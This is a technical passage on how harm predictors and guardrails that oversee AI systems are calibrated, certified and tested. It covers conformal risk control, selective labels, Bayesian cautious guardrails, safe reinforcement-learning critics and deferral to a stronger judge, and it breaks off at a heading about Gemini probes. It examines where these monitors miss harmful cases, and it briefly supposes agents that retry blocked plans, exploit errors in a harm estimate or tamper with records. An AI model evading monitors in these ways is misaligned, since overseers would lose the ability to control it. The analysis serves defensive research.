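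On familiar data, a classifier's confidence can be quite a good guide to whether it is wrong. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained an image classifier with 93% accuracy and tested how well different signals distinguished its errors from its correct answers. The AUROC was 0.923 for confidence and 0.822 for distance from the average training example of the predicted class. Adding distance to two confidence measures lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. These results come from one training run and do not cover unfamiliar images, where distance ought to be more useful.

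Distance can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. They measured how far each image's internal features lay from the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features normally vary. This distance separated dogs from familiar images barely better than chance (AUROC 0.537). Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

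Better features may not be enough, because most directions in a large feature space are irrelevant to detecting any one kind of unfamiliar input. In tests on four larger image classifiers, Li and colleagues raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average by keeping only the most useful directions. Finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions chosen for one kind could make another harder to detect.

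Overlapping features may be less of a problem for a probe on a language model's activations, since the model learned from far more varied data than three classes of photographs. But distance from the training data still measures only how unfamiliar an input is. In the four-ingredient example, all 16 combinations were in the training data, so all are at distance zero, including the two that the fit gets wrong.

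### Calibration plots and calibration within groups

A calibration plot compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, so it needs labels. The balanced four-ingredient fit is perfectly calibrated, so the plot shows no error. The average log loss (the mean of −ln of the probability given to the correct label) would not help either, because on the pairs it is 0.64, exactly the value expected if the fit's probabilities were correct.

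The error appears when the developer looks at a smaller group. For the group "A and B only", predicted harm is 1/3 and actual harm is 1. Multicalibration is the requirement that a predictor be calibrated within every group in some chosen collection. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, measure violations by

Δ = |E[h(x) · g(f(x)) · (y − f(x))]|,

where f(x) is the predicted probability, y is 1 for harmful inputs and 0 for others, h(x) is 1 for members of the group, and g(f(x)) is 1 for scores in a given range. For AB, Δ = (1/16) × (1 − 1/3) = 0.042.

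This number is small because AB is only a sixteenth of the data. If a group made up 0.1% of inputs, the same error would give a Δ of 0.0007. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also computes the calibration error within each group and reports the largest. One of its datasets has 447,998 online comments labelled for toxicity, with 13 groups based on the identities the comments mention.

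The four-ingredient fit is perfectly calibrated within every group defined by one ingredient, so its error shows up only in groups defined by at least two. Among the pairs that contain A, for example, one in three is harmful (AB but not AC or AD), and the same is true of the pairs without A. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) treats the search for a miscalibrated group as a learning problem over a chosen class of groups. If that class contains only single-ingredient groups, even a perfect search will miss the error.

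With 4,096 features there are 8,386,560 pairs. Testing them all raises the standard of evidence less than one might expect. If a single pair has a predicted harm of 1/3, three harmful cases out of three would already be surprising, since the probability would be 1/27 if the prediction were correct. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all the pairs below 5%, the developer would need 18 harmful cases out of 18.

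Collecting those cases is harder. If each feature is present in 1% of requests, independently of the others, a given pair of features appears in one request in 10,000. Collecting an average of 18 cases per pair takes about 180,000 labelled requests. A good guess about where to look is therefore valuable, and matched pairs are one way to test it.

Tax and colleagues automate part of the search for groups where a predictor's scores are wrong. Their method fits decision trees to the predictor's errors, using the input features and the predictor's score, then corrects the score and repeats. The developer chooses the features but doesn't have to specify the groups. In production at Meta, the method improved expected calibration error for 86.0% of more than 120 models.

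Trees can represent the group "A and B", but they usually choose one split at a time. In the balanced example, splitting the six pairs on A alone reveals no error. Any first split still makes a useful second split possible there because there are only four ingredients, but with thousands of features, a first split chosen by chance would rarely use a relevant one. Real data are less symmetrical, so single features will often give some hint of the error.

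### How many labels a low miss rate requires

Suppose a developer tests a predictor on n labelled harmful cases and it misses none. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence, because ln 20 is about 3.

The table also gives how many randomly chosen requests people would have to review to find the harmful cases if 100 requests in a million are harmful.

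| Harmful cases, none missed | Upper limit on miss rate | Random requests reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 600,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 million |

Even one miss weakens the result noticeably. With one miss in 300 cases, the limit rises to 1.6%.

Developers can get harmful cases with much less effort by writing them or taking them from a benchmark, but the limit then applies only if those cases resemble the ones that occur in use. They can't draw the harmful cases from flagged traffic alone, because it contains none of the harmful requests that the predictor missed.

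The cases must also be independent. If 300 test prompts are paraphrases of ten attacks, the effective sample may be closer to ten, for which the limit is 26%. Patel and Jung (2026) encountered this problem with laser-based car detection in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, because successive frames of a recording are not independent. When they counted whole recordings, neither of their two datasets was large enough to confirm any of the error limits they considered.

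When Patel and Jung counted frames instead, some thresholds that met a limit in clear weather broke it in rain, even though the AUROC had not fallen. Something similar happened with the probes reused on new models.

Trying many thresholds on the same labels also raises the number of labels needed. Gogulapati corrected for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. For a rule that makes no errors on n accepted images, this correction raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3/n to about 8.7/n. To certify an error rate below 5%, a rule then had to accept at least 171 images without a mistake. With 250 labelled images, Gogulapati could not certify any threshold for two of the five scores.

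The 3/n limit also applies only to the average miss rate across harmful cases. Suppose the pair CD makes up 0.5% of harmful cases and the predictor misses every CD case. A random sample of 300 harmful cases has a 22% chance of containing no CD cases, so the predictor could still pass the test.

### Missing outcomes

Acting on a prediction often removes the evidence needed to check it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this the selective labels problem and illustrates it with bail. A court can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases them. If the judge detains someone who would have committed no crime, no record shows the mistake.

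A harm predictor that blocks an AI agent's action creates the same gap, because nobody observes what the action would have done. Developers can discover a missed harmful action from the damage it causes, but they get no such evidence when the predictor blocks a harmless one. A developer who tightens the threshold after each incident may therefore make it far too strict without noticing. In the four-ingredient example, a threshold below 1/3 blocks all six pairs, so the developer would never observe that four of them are harmless.

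Retraining a harm predictor on only the outcomes that remain can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers models whose decisions influence the data they later receive. It gives an example in which every accepted case has the same input and the same label, so the data contain no information about the rejected cases. Training only on the accepted cases can then produce a model arbitrarily far from the one the full data would support.

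The problem is smaller for chatbots when the text alone shows whether a request is harmful, because reviewers can read blocked requests and judge them. It remains when harm depends on something outside the text, such as whether the sender has permission to scan a network.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar data

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested how well thresholds set on one dataset work on another, for example when moving from news articles to social media posts. The system released an output only if its reliability score reached the threshold. Kotte set the thresholds by conformal risk control, a method covered in the next section, with a target error rate of at most 10% among released outputs. The tasks were mainly extracting names from text and answering questions, so the errors were wrong answers rather than harm.

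The fixed thresholds missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers. Thresholds that adapted to errors among released outputs also missed it on 14, at all seven adaptation speeds tested. In the remaining cases, the system released almost nothing.

A third method, a monitor with full feedback, received feedback on whether each output was wrong, including outputs the system had withheld. It met the target on all 16 transfers, but only because it released almost nothing. It was more useful on easier data, where it released 65% of outputs in a test with a 10% target and 97% in a test with a 40% target.

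The transfers were very demanding, with the models wrong on 40% to 84% of the new data when nothing was withheld. If a system releases a share p of its outputs and meets the 10% target, its overall error rate μ can be at most 0.1p + (1 − p), even if every withheld output is wrong. It must therefore withhold at least (μ − 0.1)/0.9 of its outputs, which is 33% when μ is 40% and 82% when μ is 84%. With an imperfect score, the system also withholds some correct outputs, so it must withhold more in total.

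The result for adaptive thresholds calls for some caution because, as Kotte states the update rule, an error lowers the threshold, which releases more outputs instead of fewer. This would explain why the adaptive system released at least 95% of outputs in several runs although about half of them were wrong. Even with the rule reversed, the system would probably miss its target, because the rule would hold the share of all outputs that are both released and wrong near 10%. If the system released half its outputs, about 20% of those released would be wrong.

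Kotte also proves that feedback on released outputs alone cannot guarantee the target if the data may change in any way at any time. The system has to decide whether to release an output before learning whether it is wrong, so an adversary can make the first released output wrong. The error rate among released outputs is then 100%, and the system can avoid this only by never releasing anything.

The same adversary would also defeat a monitor that learns about withheld outputs, unless the monitor can check each output before release. The proof alone therefore does not show that full feedback solves the problem. In practice, full feedback helps when the data change and then stay stable, because the monitor can withhold everything after the change, learn how common errors now are, and start releasing outputs once the evidence is good enough. A monitor that learns only from the outputs it releases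 has to risk errors to get the same information. With this limited feedback, Kotte's monitor missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers.

### Audited labels

Labelling every case is usually too expensive, but a developer can get some of the benefit by labelling a random sample of both blocked and allowed cases. In *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) let the chance of labelling a case depend on the input, as long as that chance is known and never zero. They then weight each labelled case by the inverse of that chance. They mention safety classifiers for language models as one use.

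For example, auditors might label 10% of requests with scores near the threshold and 0.1% of the rest. Each harmful request they find in the first group counts as 10, and each one in the second group counts as 1,000. The estimated total of harmful requests is correct on average, though a single find in the second group can change it a lot.

To decide when a threshold is safe, Xu and colleagues use a running bet that starts with a wealth of 1. After each request, they multiply the wealth by

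1 + λ(θ − (L/q) · R),

where θ is the limit on risk, λ is the size of the bet, q is the chance of labelling the request, L is 1 if auditors labelled it and 0 otherwise, and R is the loss, here 1 if the system let through a harmful request. If the true risk is at or above θ, the bet cannot gain on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A developer can therefore check after every request and accept the threshold once the wealth reaches 20.

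A low labelling rate slows this down because λ has to be small enough to keep the wealth from going negative. Suppose the labelling rate q is 0.1% for every request, and the limit θ on the share of all requests that are harmful and let through (not the miss rate) is 1%. The wealth then takes about 300,000 requests to reach 20, even if auditors find no harm. They would label about 300 of those requests, which matches the 3/n rule. The guarantee assumes that requests are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it does not cover later changes in the traffic.

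Audited labels can also show where a predictor fails. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) split a small labelled sample from the new population in two. They use one part to train an audit model, which estimates the chance that the old predictor is right on a given input. They use the other part to calibrate prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to contain the true one. For a harm predictor, the set could be "safe", "unsafe" or both.

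Ordinary conformal prediction can guarantee that 90% of its prediction sets contain the true label, but only on average. It could meet that guarantee by covering every familiar input and missing the 10% that are unfamiliar. Zhou and colleagues use the audit model to give larger sets to inputs where the old predictor is probably wrong. In one test, they trained a tumour classifier on images from one hospital, then took 10% of the new images from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled images, all methods reached 90% coverage overall. The standard method covered less than 90% of the images where the classifier was unreliable. The audited versions covered more of those images, and their sets were not much larger on average.

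One version also guarantees coverage within groups that the audit model defines, such as inputs where the old predictor has at most a 70% chance of being right. If the audit model puts some inputs in the wrong group, the guarantee for the true group weakens to

1 − α − (1 + α) · P(wrong group) / P(true group),

where 1 − α is the intended coverage. Suppose the intended coverage is 90%, the unreliable group is 10% of inputs, and the audit model misplaces 2% of all inputs. The guarantee for that group is then 0.9 − 1.1 × 0.02/0.10, or 68%.

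An audit model can also be misspecified. At a threshold of 0.5, the logistic fit in the four-ingredient example is wrong only on AB and CD. A linear audit model given the four ingredients cannot separate these two from AC and BD, for the same reason the original predictor could not. Adding the old predictor's score as an input does not help, because all four pairs have the same score. The audit model needs a way to represent combinations, such as products of ingredients, and enough cases of AB and CD in the audited sample to learn from.

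## What a safety margin buys

A developer who suspects that a harm predictor is wrong, but cannot find out where, can still use it with a safety margin. The developer can lower the threshold for flagging an input, or replace the best estimate of harm with an upper estimate, such as the highest score in an ensemble. The developer can also add a penalty for uncertainty, which raises the score most where the predictor has the least evidence. With each of these margins, the developer accepts more false flags in the hope of missing fewer harmful inputs.

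An upper estimate that adds the same amount to every score is just a lower threshold. Adding 1 to every input's log-odds and flagging at 50% selects exactly the inputs that a threshold of 27% would select without the addition. A penalty for uncertainty is different because it can change the ranking. It can lift an unfamiliar attack above the threshold, but it can do the same to the cake recipe in a rare dialect. (Pessimistic reward models apply the same penalty with the sign reversed.)

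### The price in the four-ingredient example

The balanced logistic fit gives all six pairs of ingredients a score of 1/3 and classifies every other combination correctly, which leaves two useful choices of threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful combinations missed | Harmless combinations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1/3 and 1 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Between 0 and 1/3 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 9 |

The lower threshold catches AB and CD but also flags AC, AD, BC and BD. It adds two false flags for each miss it prevents, so it is worth using if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false flag. No other threshold does better, because a threshold can't separate inputs with the same score. Flagging a random half of the pairs would, on average, give results midway between the two rows.

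A margin can help even less when the score ranks cases wrongly. When AB was ten times as common in training, the fit gave AB a score of 0.91, the four harmless pairs 0.46 and CD 0.07. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 then flags all four harmless pairs and still misses CD. The system catches CD only if the threshold falls below 0.07.

With smoother scores, the false-flag rate that a developer must accept to reach a given miss rate depends on how well the predictor ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. The table gives this rate, assuming that harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width.

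| AUROC | To miss 5% | To miss 1% | To miss 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 82% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 17% | 42% |
| 0.999 | 0.3% | 2% | 10% |

Schwarz's Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.70 on the matched pairs. On this estimate, a developer who wanted the probe to miss only 5% of harmful requests would have to block about four fifths of legitimate ones.

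### Bounded errors and wrong orderings

A safety margin works well if the predictor's errors have a known maximum size. Suppose the predicted log-odds of harm are always within ε of the true log-odds, and the developer wants to flag every input whose true log-odds are at least T. Lowering the threshold from T to T − ε achieves this. Every flagged input then has true log-odds of at least T − 2ε, so false flags are limited to inputs fairly close to T. If T corresponds to a 1% probability of harm and ε is 1, the threshold falls to 0.37%, and the system never flags an input whose true probability of harm is below 0.14%.

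*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of reasoning. If a predictor's probability is within δ of the probability it is meant to approximate, and the predictor's probability is at least δ inside some interval, then the target probability is also in that interval.

The same arithmetic explains why margins fail in the four-ingredient example. The fit's error on AB is 2/3. A margin of that size catches AB, but the limit on false flags becomes 1 − 4/3, which is below zero and so doesn't rule out any false flags. More generally, if the fit scores a harmful input below a harmless one, its largest error must be at least half the true gap between them. That gap is wide when one input is plainly harmful and the other plainly harmless, so a margin large enough to cover the error will usually flag both.

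Developers seldom know a predictor's largest error, but they can still use labelled cases to choose a threshold that is guaranteed to keep the average miss rate below a set level.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control works with any predictor, good or bad. To keep the miss rate at or below a target α, the developer follows these steps.

1. Collect n harmful cases that played no part in training the predictor, and score them.
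2. For each possible threshold τ, count the cases that score below it. Call this number m(τ).
3. Choose the highest threshold for which (m(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen case as if the system had already missed it. For a general loss between 0 and B that never increases as the threshold falls, the condition is

(n/(n + 1)) · R̂(τ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R̂(τ) is the average loss on the n cases. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α.

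With 99 harmful cases and a target of 5%, the condition allows four misses, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The system misses a new harmful case only if that case scores below this threshold, which puts it among the five lowest of the 100 cases, including itself. If each of the 100 is equally likely to have any rank, the chance of a miss is 5%.

That last assumption is called exchangeability. The calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, which is true of independent draws from one fixed source. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) lists the other conditions: losses must be bounded, a more cautious choice must never have a larger loss, and the most cautious choice must always meet the target. Updating the predictor after choosing the threshold voids the guarantee.

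*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over possible sets of calibration data as well as new cases. A target of 1% requires only 99 harmful cases, whereas the 3/n rule in the previous section required 300. But if the developer sets the threshold at the lowest of 99 scores, there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the threshold's true miss rate exceeds 1%. With 300 cases, the chance is 5%.

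The guarantee is also an average over kinds of harm. In the balanced four-ingredient example, AB and CD make up 2/7 (about 29%) of the harmful combinations. With plenty of calibration data and a target miss rate of 30%, conformal risk control would choose a threshold above 1/3 and miss every case of AB and CD. With a target of 25%, it would choose a threshold that flags all six pairs.

The guarantee does not limit false flags. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theory of guardrails for AI agents that use tools, notes that a system can meet its certificate by blocking everything. Ray adds that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, data collected without blocking may no longer be enough to determine the trade-off between misses and false flags. For instance, suppose a guardrail misses 5% of harmful plans, and a blocked agent keeps trying new ones. If the guardrail's errors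 on successive plans are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 harmful plans gets through is 64%.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) proposes also using conformal risk control to set the point at which a system hands a case to a more careful model.

### Too few known hazards

A small calibration set limits how low a miss rate can be certified. Even if a threshold misses none of the n harmful cases, the left side of the condition is still 1/(n + 1), so a target below that can be met only by flagging everything. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) ran into this limit when screening orders for synthetic DNA. The study had 200 known hazards and 400 harmless items. It held out each of ten biological families of hazards in turn to test how the screen would handle an unfamiliar kind.

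Dividing the other hazards between training and calibration left about 55 for setting the threshold. That is too few to certify a miss rate below about 1.8%, and a target of 0.1% would need at least 999. Hasan used a target of 5%, which at this sample size lets the threshold miss exactly one calibration hazard.

The held-out family also violates exchangeability, because its hazards differ from those used to set the threshold. Hasan allowed for this by adding the total variation distance between the calibration and test scores to the certified limit on the miss rate. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 depending on the family, which raised the limit from 5% to between 24% and 49%.

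The screen missed none of the 138 held-out hazards and flagged only one of the 276 harmless test items. Pooling the families gives an upper limit of about 2% on the miss rate, but this assumes the hazards are independent, and hazards within a family resemble one another. Each family supplied only 5 to 29 hazards, so missing none is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 10% in the largest family and 45% in the smallest.

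The certified figures are less reliable than "certified" suggests, because they depend on a distance that Hasan estimated from 50-bin histograms and describes as a coarse approximation, not an upper bound. Sparse histograms tend to exaggerate differences, and the family with the fewest test items (15) had the largest estimated distance. The correct allowance could be larger or smaller than the one used.

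The screen combined several signals, and Hasan also tested each alone. One signal barely separated the held-out hazards from harmless items. To meet the 5% target with that signal, conformal risk control had to set the threshold below the score of every harmless test item. Its guarantee held, but the screen was useless because it flagged every harmless test item for all ten families. The top row of the earlier table describes this case.

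### Limiting false flags instead

A developer can also apply the method to harmless cases, to protect legitimate users from too many false flags. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, did this for classifiers that detect phishing and spam. They scored 2,000 legitimate emails and gave each new email x the value

p(x) = (1 + number of legitimate emails that score at least as high as x) / 2,001.

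With a target of 1%, the system flags x if p(x) ≤ 0.01, which means at most 19 of the 2,000 legitimate emails score at least as high as x. The table compares this rule with a threshold tuned to the same target on a separate validation set. "Caught" is the share of unwanted emails that the system flags.

| Classifier | False flags, tuned | False flags, conformal | Caught, tuned | Caught, conformal |
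|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

For Claude, the conformal rule cut false flags by four fifths but doubled the miss rate. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common unwanted email is. If 2% of 10,000 emails are unwanted, the rule prevents about 314 false flags and causes about 13 more misses, so the rule is worth using if a miss is less than about 25 times as bad as a false flag.

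GPT-4o's loss was much larger because it gave only ten distinct scores. Many emails were tied, and the threshold could only move from one score to the next. The conformal rule ended up far below its 1% target and missed almost half of the unwanted emails. When Bista and colleagues instead sampled GPT-4o's answers at random, averaging three scores per email raised the share of unwanted emails caught from 28.5% to 73.2%, while false flags stayed at about 0.5%.

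Ties probably also explain part of the conformal rule's advantage. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so chance alone can hardly explain a 4% false-flag rate when the target was 1%. If a tuned threshold lands on a score that several emails share, it flags all of them, whereas the conformal rule counts ties against flagging. Bista and colleagues stress that their method leaves the ranking unchanged, and that someone who knew the test labels could have picked the same threshold. The guarantee also depends on the source of the emails. When they calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false-flag rate was 2.1%, about twice the target.

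### The most cautious plausible theory

Conformal methods adjust only the threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes raising the estimate of harm, by an amount that varies between actions. The proposed guardrail uses many theories of the world, each of which gives probabilities for observations and for whether an action will cause harm. Each theory starts with a prior weight. As data arrive, the guardrail multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory gave to the data, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

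Suppose three theories remain, and they disagree about a proposed action.

| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 1% |
| Second | 25% | 10% |
| Third | 5% | 90% |

The weighted average of the theories' predictions of harm is 7.7%. The cautious guardrail instead uses the highest prediction from any plausible theory. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction κ of the combined weight of itself and all more probable theories. The second theory's share of that combined weight is 26%, and the third's is 5%. Setting κ at 10% therefore excludes the third theory and gives an estimate of 10%, while lowering κ to 1% includes it and raises the estimate to 90%.

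Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that if κ is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the cautious estimate for any action. The inverse of the true theory's weight does not rise on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Unless that happens, the true theory keeps enough weight to count as plausible, and the cautious estimate, which is the highest prediction of any plausible theory, is at least as high as the true theory's prediction.

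The theorem assumes that the list of theories is finite or countable and includes the true theory with positive prior weight. It also requires the developer to set κ low enough for that weight, although nobody knows which theory is true. The system must compute the weights exactly and find the worst plausible theory before each action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list these computations among their open problems, along with the risk that an agent learns to exploit errors in the estimate.

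At least one of the theories must also define harm correctly. A theory that defines harm by what happens and one that defines it by what is recorded make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so accurate data cannot distinguish them. A small enough κ keeps both in the plausible set. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

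The observations don't have to be independent. If they are, and no two theories make identical predictions, the system can use a simpler rule, which is to pick the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm (the third theory in the table) and use its prediction as the bound. This bound holds once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough.

### Testing the guardrail on an exploding bandit

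Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten known yes/no features, and its average reward is the number of its "yes" features that are on a hidden list. Individual rewards vary around that average, and if one exceeds a fixed threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The arms with the highest average rewards therefore tend to be the most dangerous. The agent plays up to 25 rounds. It starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and learns from each reward. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a limit C.

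In 10,000 episodes, the cautious guardrail's behaviour depended heavily on κ. It blocked few arms when κ was near 1, and explosions were frequent. With κ near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail using the plain weighted average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The simpler rule for independent data was about as restrictive as a very low κ.

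For a 95% guarantee with 1,024 equally likely lists, the theorem requires κ to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The agent hardly acts when κ is that low. At high values of κ, the estimate was usually too low for the arms that matter most, those with a true 50% chance of exploding.

Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list had many deaths at C = 0.1, because limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If every permitted action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 rounds is 93%.

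### When no theory on the list is true

The hidden list was always among the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment does not test misspecification. If the true theory has zero prior weight, no amount of data can increase it, and the theorem no longer applies. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that with independent observations the weight then moves to the theories closest to the truth, measured by the same divergence that a misspecified logistic fit minimizes.

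In the balanced four-ingredient example, suppose every theory on the list is a linear score passed through a sigmoid. With enough labelled cases, the plausible theories all give AB a probability of harm near 1/3, as an ensemble of logistic fits would, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.4 allows it.

More data makes this worse. Early on, many theories are plausible and some may predict that AB is dangerous, so the guardrail may well block it. As evidence rules out those theories, the margin shrinks to zero while the error stays the same.

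Later proposals still rely on some version of the premise that the true theory is on the list. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose model of the world also allows a reward of −L, a large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose. It gives control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or lower. If the only alternatives are a permanent reward of 1 and a permanent loss, the agent hands over control once the chance of the loss reaches about 2% when L is 100, or 0.2% when L is 1,000.

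Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that if a sufficiently simple program can recognise some kind of event, the agent's own policy will not cause it until a mentor has. The agent can therefore treat novelty as a warning even when it has no specific theory of the danger. But the proof that it performs well still assumes that the true environment has positive prior weight.

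Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose a predictor trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, with a guardrail that withholds any answer whose release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by a set amount. They acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. Their safety result compares the trained predictor with that posterior, so it does not cover hazards to which the posterior assigns too low a probability.

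Many individually acceptable answers could add up to a serious risk. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects simply added, a 0.1% chance of harm would become 13%. A developer has to check the total separately, for example by dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers.

### Cautious cost estimates in reinforcement learning

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards while a second network, called a safety critic, estimates the future harm from each action. A conservative safety critic is designed to overestimate this harm. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this often inflates or flattens the estimates until the agent stops improving.

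The flattening matters because an agent learns to be safer from differences between estimated costs. Suppose three actions have costs of 2, 5 and 8. Adding 5 to each estimate would leave the differences intact. If a cautious predictor instead estimates 9, 9.5 and 10, the most dangerous action still ranks highest, but the agent has little reason to prefer one action to another. A threshold would still work because it needs only the ranking, but the agent may not learn to be safer from these estimates.

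Bethell and colleagues' remedy, the Uncertain Safety Critic, pushes cost estimates up more for uncertain examples. It measures each example's uncertainty u by how strongly the example could change the critic's parameters, and weights the upward push by ln(1 + u). The weight doubles where the predicted cost is above average. The method also moves the estimates for the most uncertain examples towards those for similar examples with low uncertainty.

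The table gives average reward and average cost for each task, in that order.

| Task | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
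| HalfCheetah | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic had a lower cost than the conservative one on five of the six tasks and a higher reward on four, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation in the results. It had the lowest cost of the three on only half the tasks. The advertised cut of about 40% in safety violations is relative to an agent with no safety critic. On CarButton1, where that agent's cost was 9.50, the conservative critic did slightly better than the new one.

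These rewards give the original complaint only mixed support, since the conservative critic produced higher rewards than the ordinary one on four of the six tasks. Comparing the critics' estimates with the true hazards on CarGoal2 gives better evidence. The error in the slope of the estimated cost was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 0.10 for the new one. However, the conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe regions. Its estimates could identify a dangerous region but were a poor guide to getting out of it.

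*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explicitly limits how cautious its cost function can be. The agents learn from recorded data with at most 100 unsafe examples, and sometimes none. A language model reads a description of the safety rule and writes a cost function that also marks situations close to unsafe ones as unsafe. The function should catch every known unsafe example, and the share of safe data it marks as unsafe should fall within a range fixed in advance. If the share is outside that range, the language model tries again.

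The agent then predicts several steps ahead with an ensemble of learned models and assumes the worst outcome any of them predicts. The basic guarantee for this upper estimate holds only if the true outcome is among the ensemble's predictions, which Xue and colleagues acknowledge is rarely the case. Marking nearby situations as unsafe helps because the models then have to predict fewer steps ahead, so their errors accumulate less.

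## Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

In the four-ingredient example, a threshold low enough to catch AB and CD also flags four harmless pairs. A second judge that can tell the harmful pairs from the harmless ones would avoid those false flags. A deferral band is a range of scores around the threshold for which the system sends the case to such a judge, usually a larger language model or a person. The band is bounded by two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and the system treats a case with score s as follows:

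- If s ≤ τ₁, the system lets it through.
- If τ₁ < s < τ₂, the second judge decides.
- If s ≥ τ₂, the system flags it.

The balanced logistic fit scores all six pairs at 1/3, so with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 they go to the second judge. The fit classifies the other ten combinations correctly. If the second judge is right about all six pairs, no errors remain, and only six of the 16 cases require a call to it.

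The band works here because the pairs the fit gets wrong are the ones it is uncertain about. If we use the fit from the data in which AB was ten times as common, the same band sends the judge only the four harmless pairs, which a threshold of 0.5 would have let through anyway. The harmful pair CD scores 0.07, so it passes without a check.

### Where to put the two thresholds

The best band depends on the price of a call to the judge. As before, p is the calibrated probability of harm, c_m the cost of a miss and c_f the cost of a false flag. If a call costs k and the judge is always right, deferring is cheapest when k is below the expected cost of both letting the case through and flagging it, which means

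k/c_m < p < 1 − k/c_f.

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag, and calling the judge is a tenth as bad as a false flag, the band of probabilities worth passing to the judge runs from about 0.1% to 90%. Without a judge, the threshold would be 1%, so the band extends much further above the threshold than below it. The band is narrower if the judge makes mistakes, because fewer cases are then worth passing on.

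Kramár and colleagues first describe a symmetric band around the threshold, then let its two ends move separately. Their procedure starts by deferring every case to the stronger judge, then returns cases to the first predictor from either end of the score range, choosing the end where error rises least per call avoided. Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probes apply the same idea within a single probe, computing the higher-order terms only for uncertain inputs.

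### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

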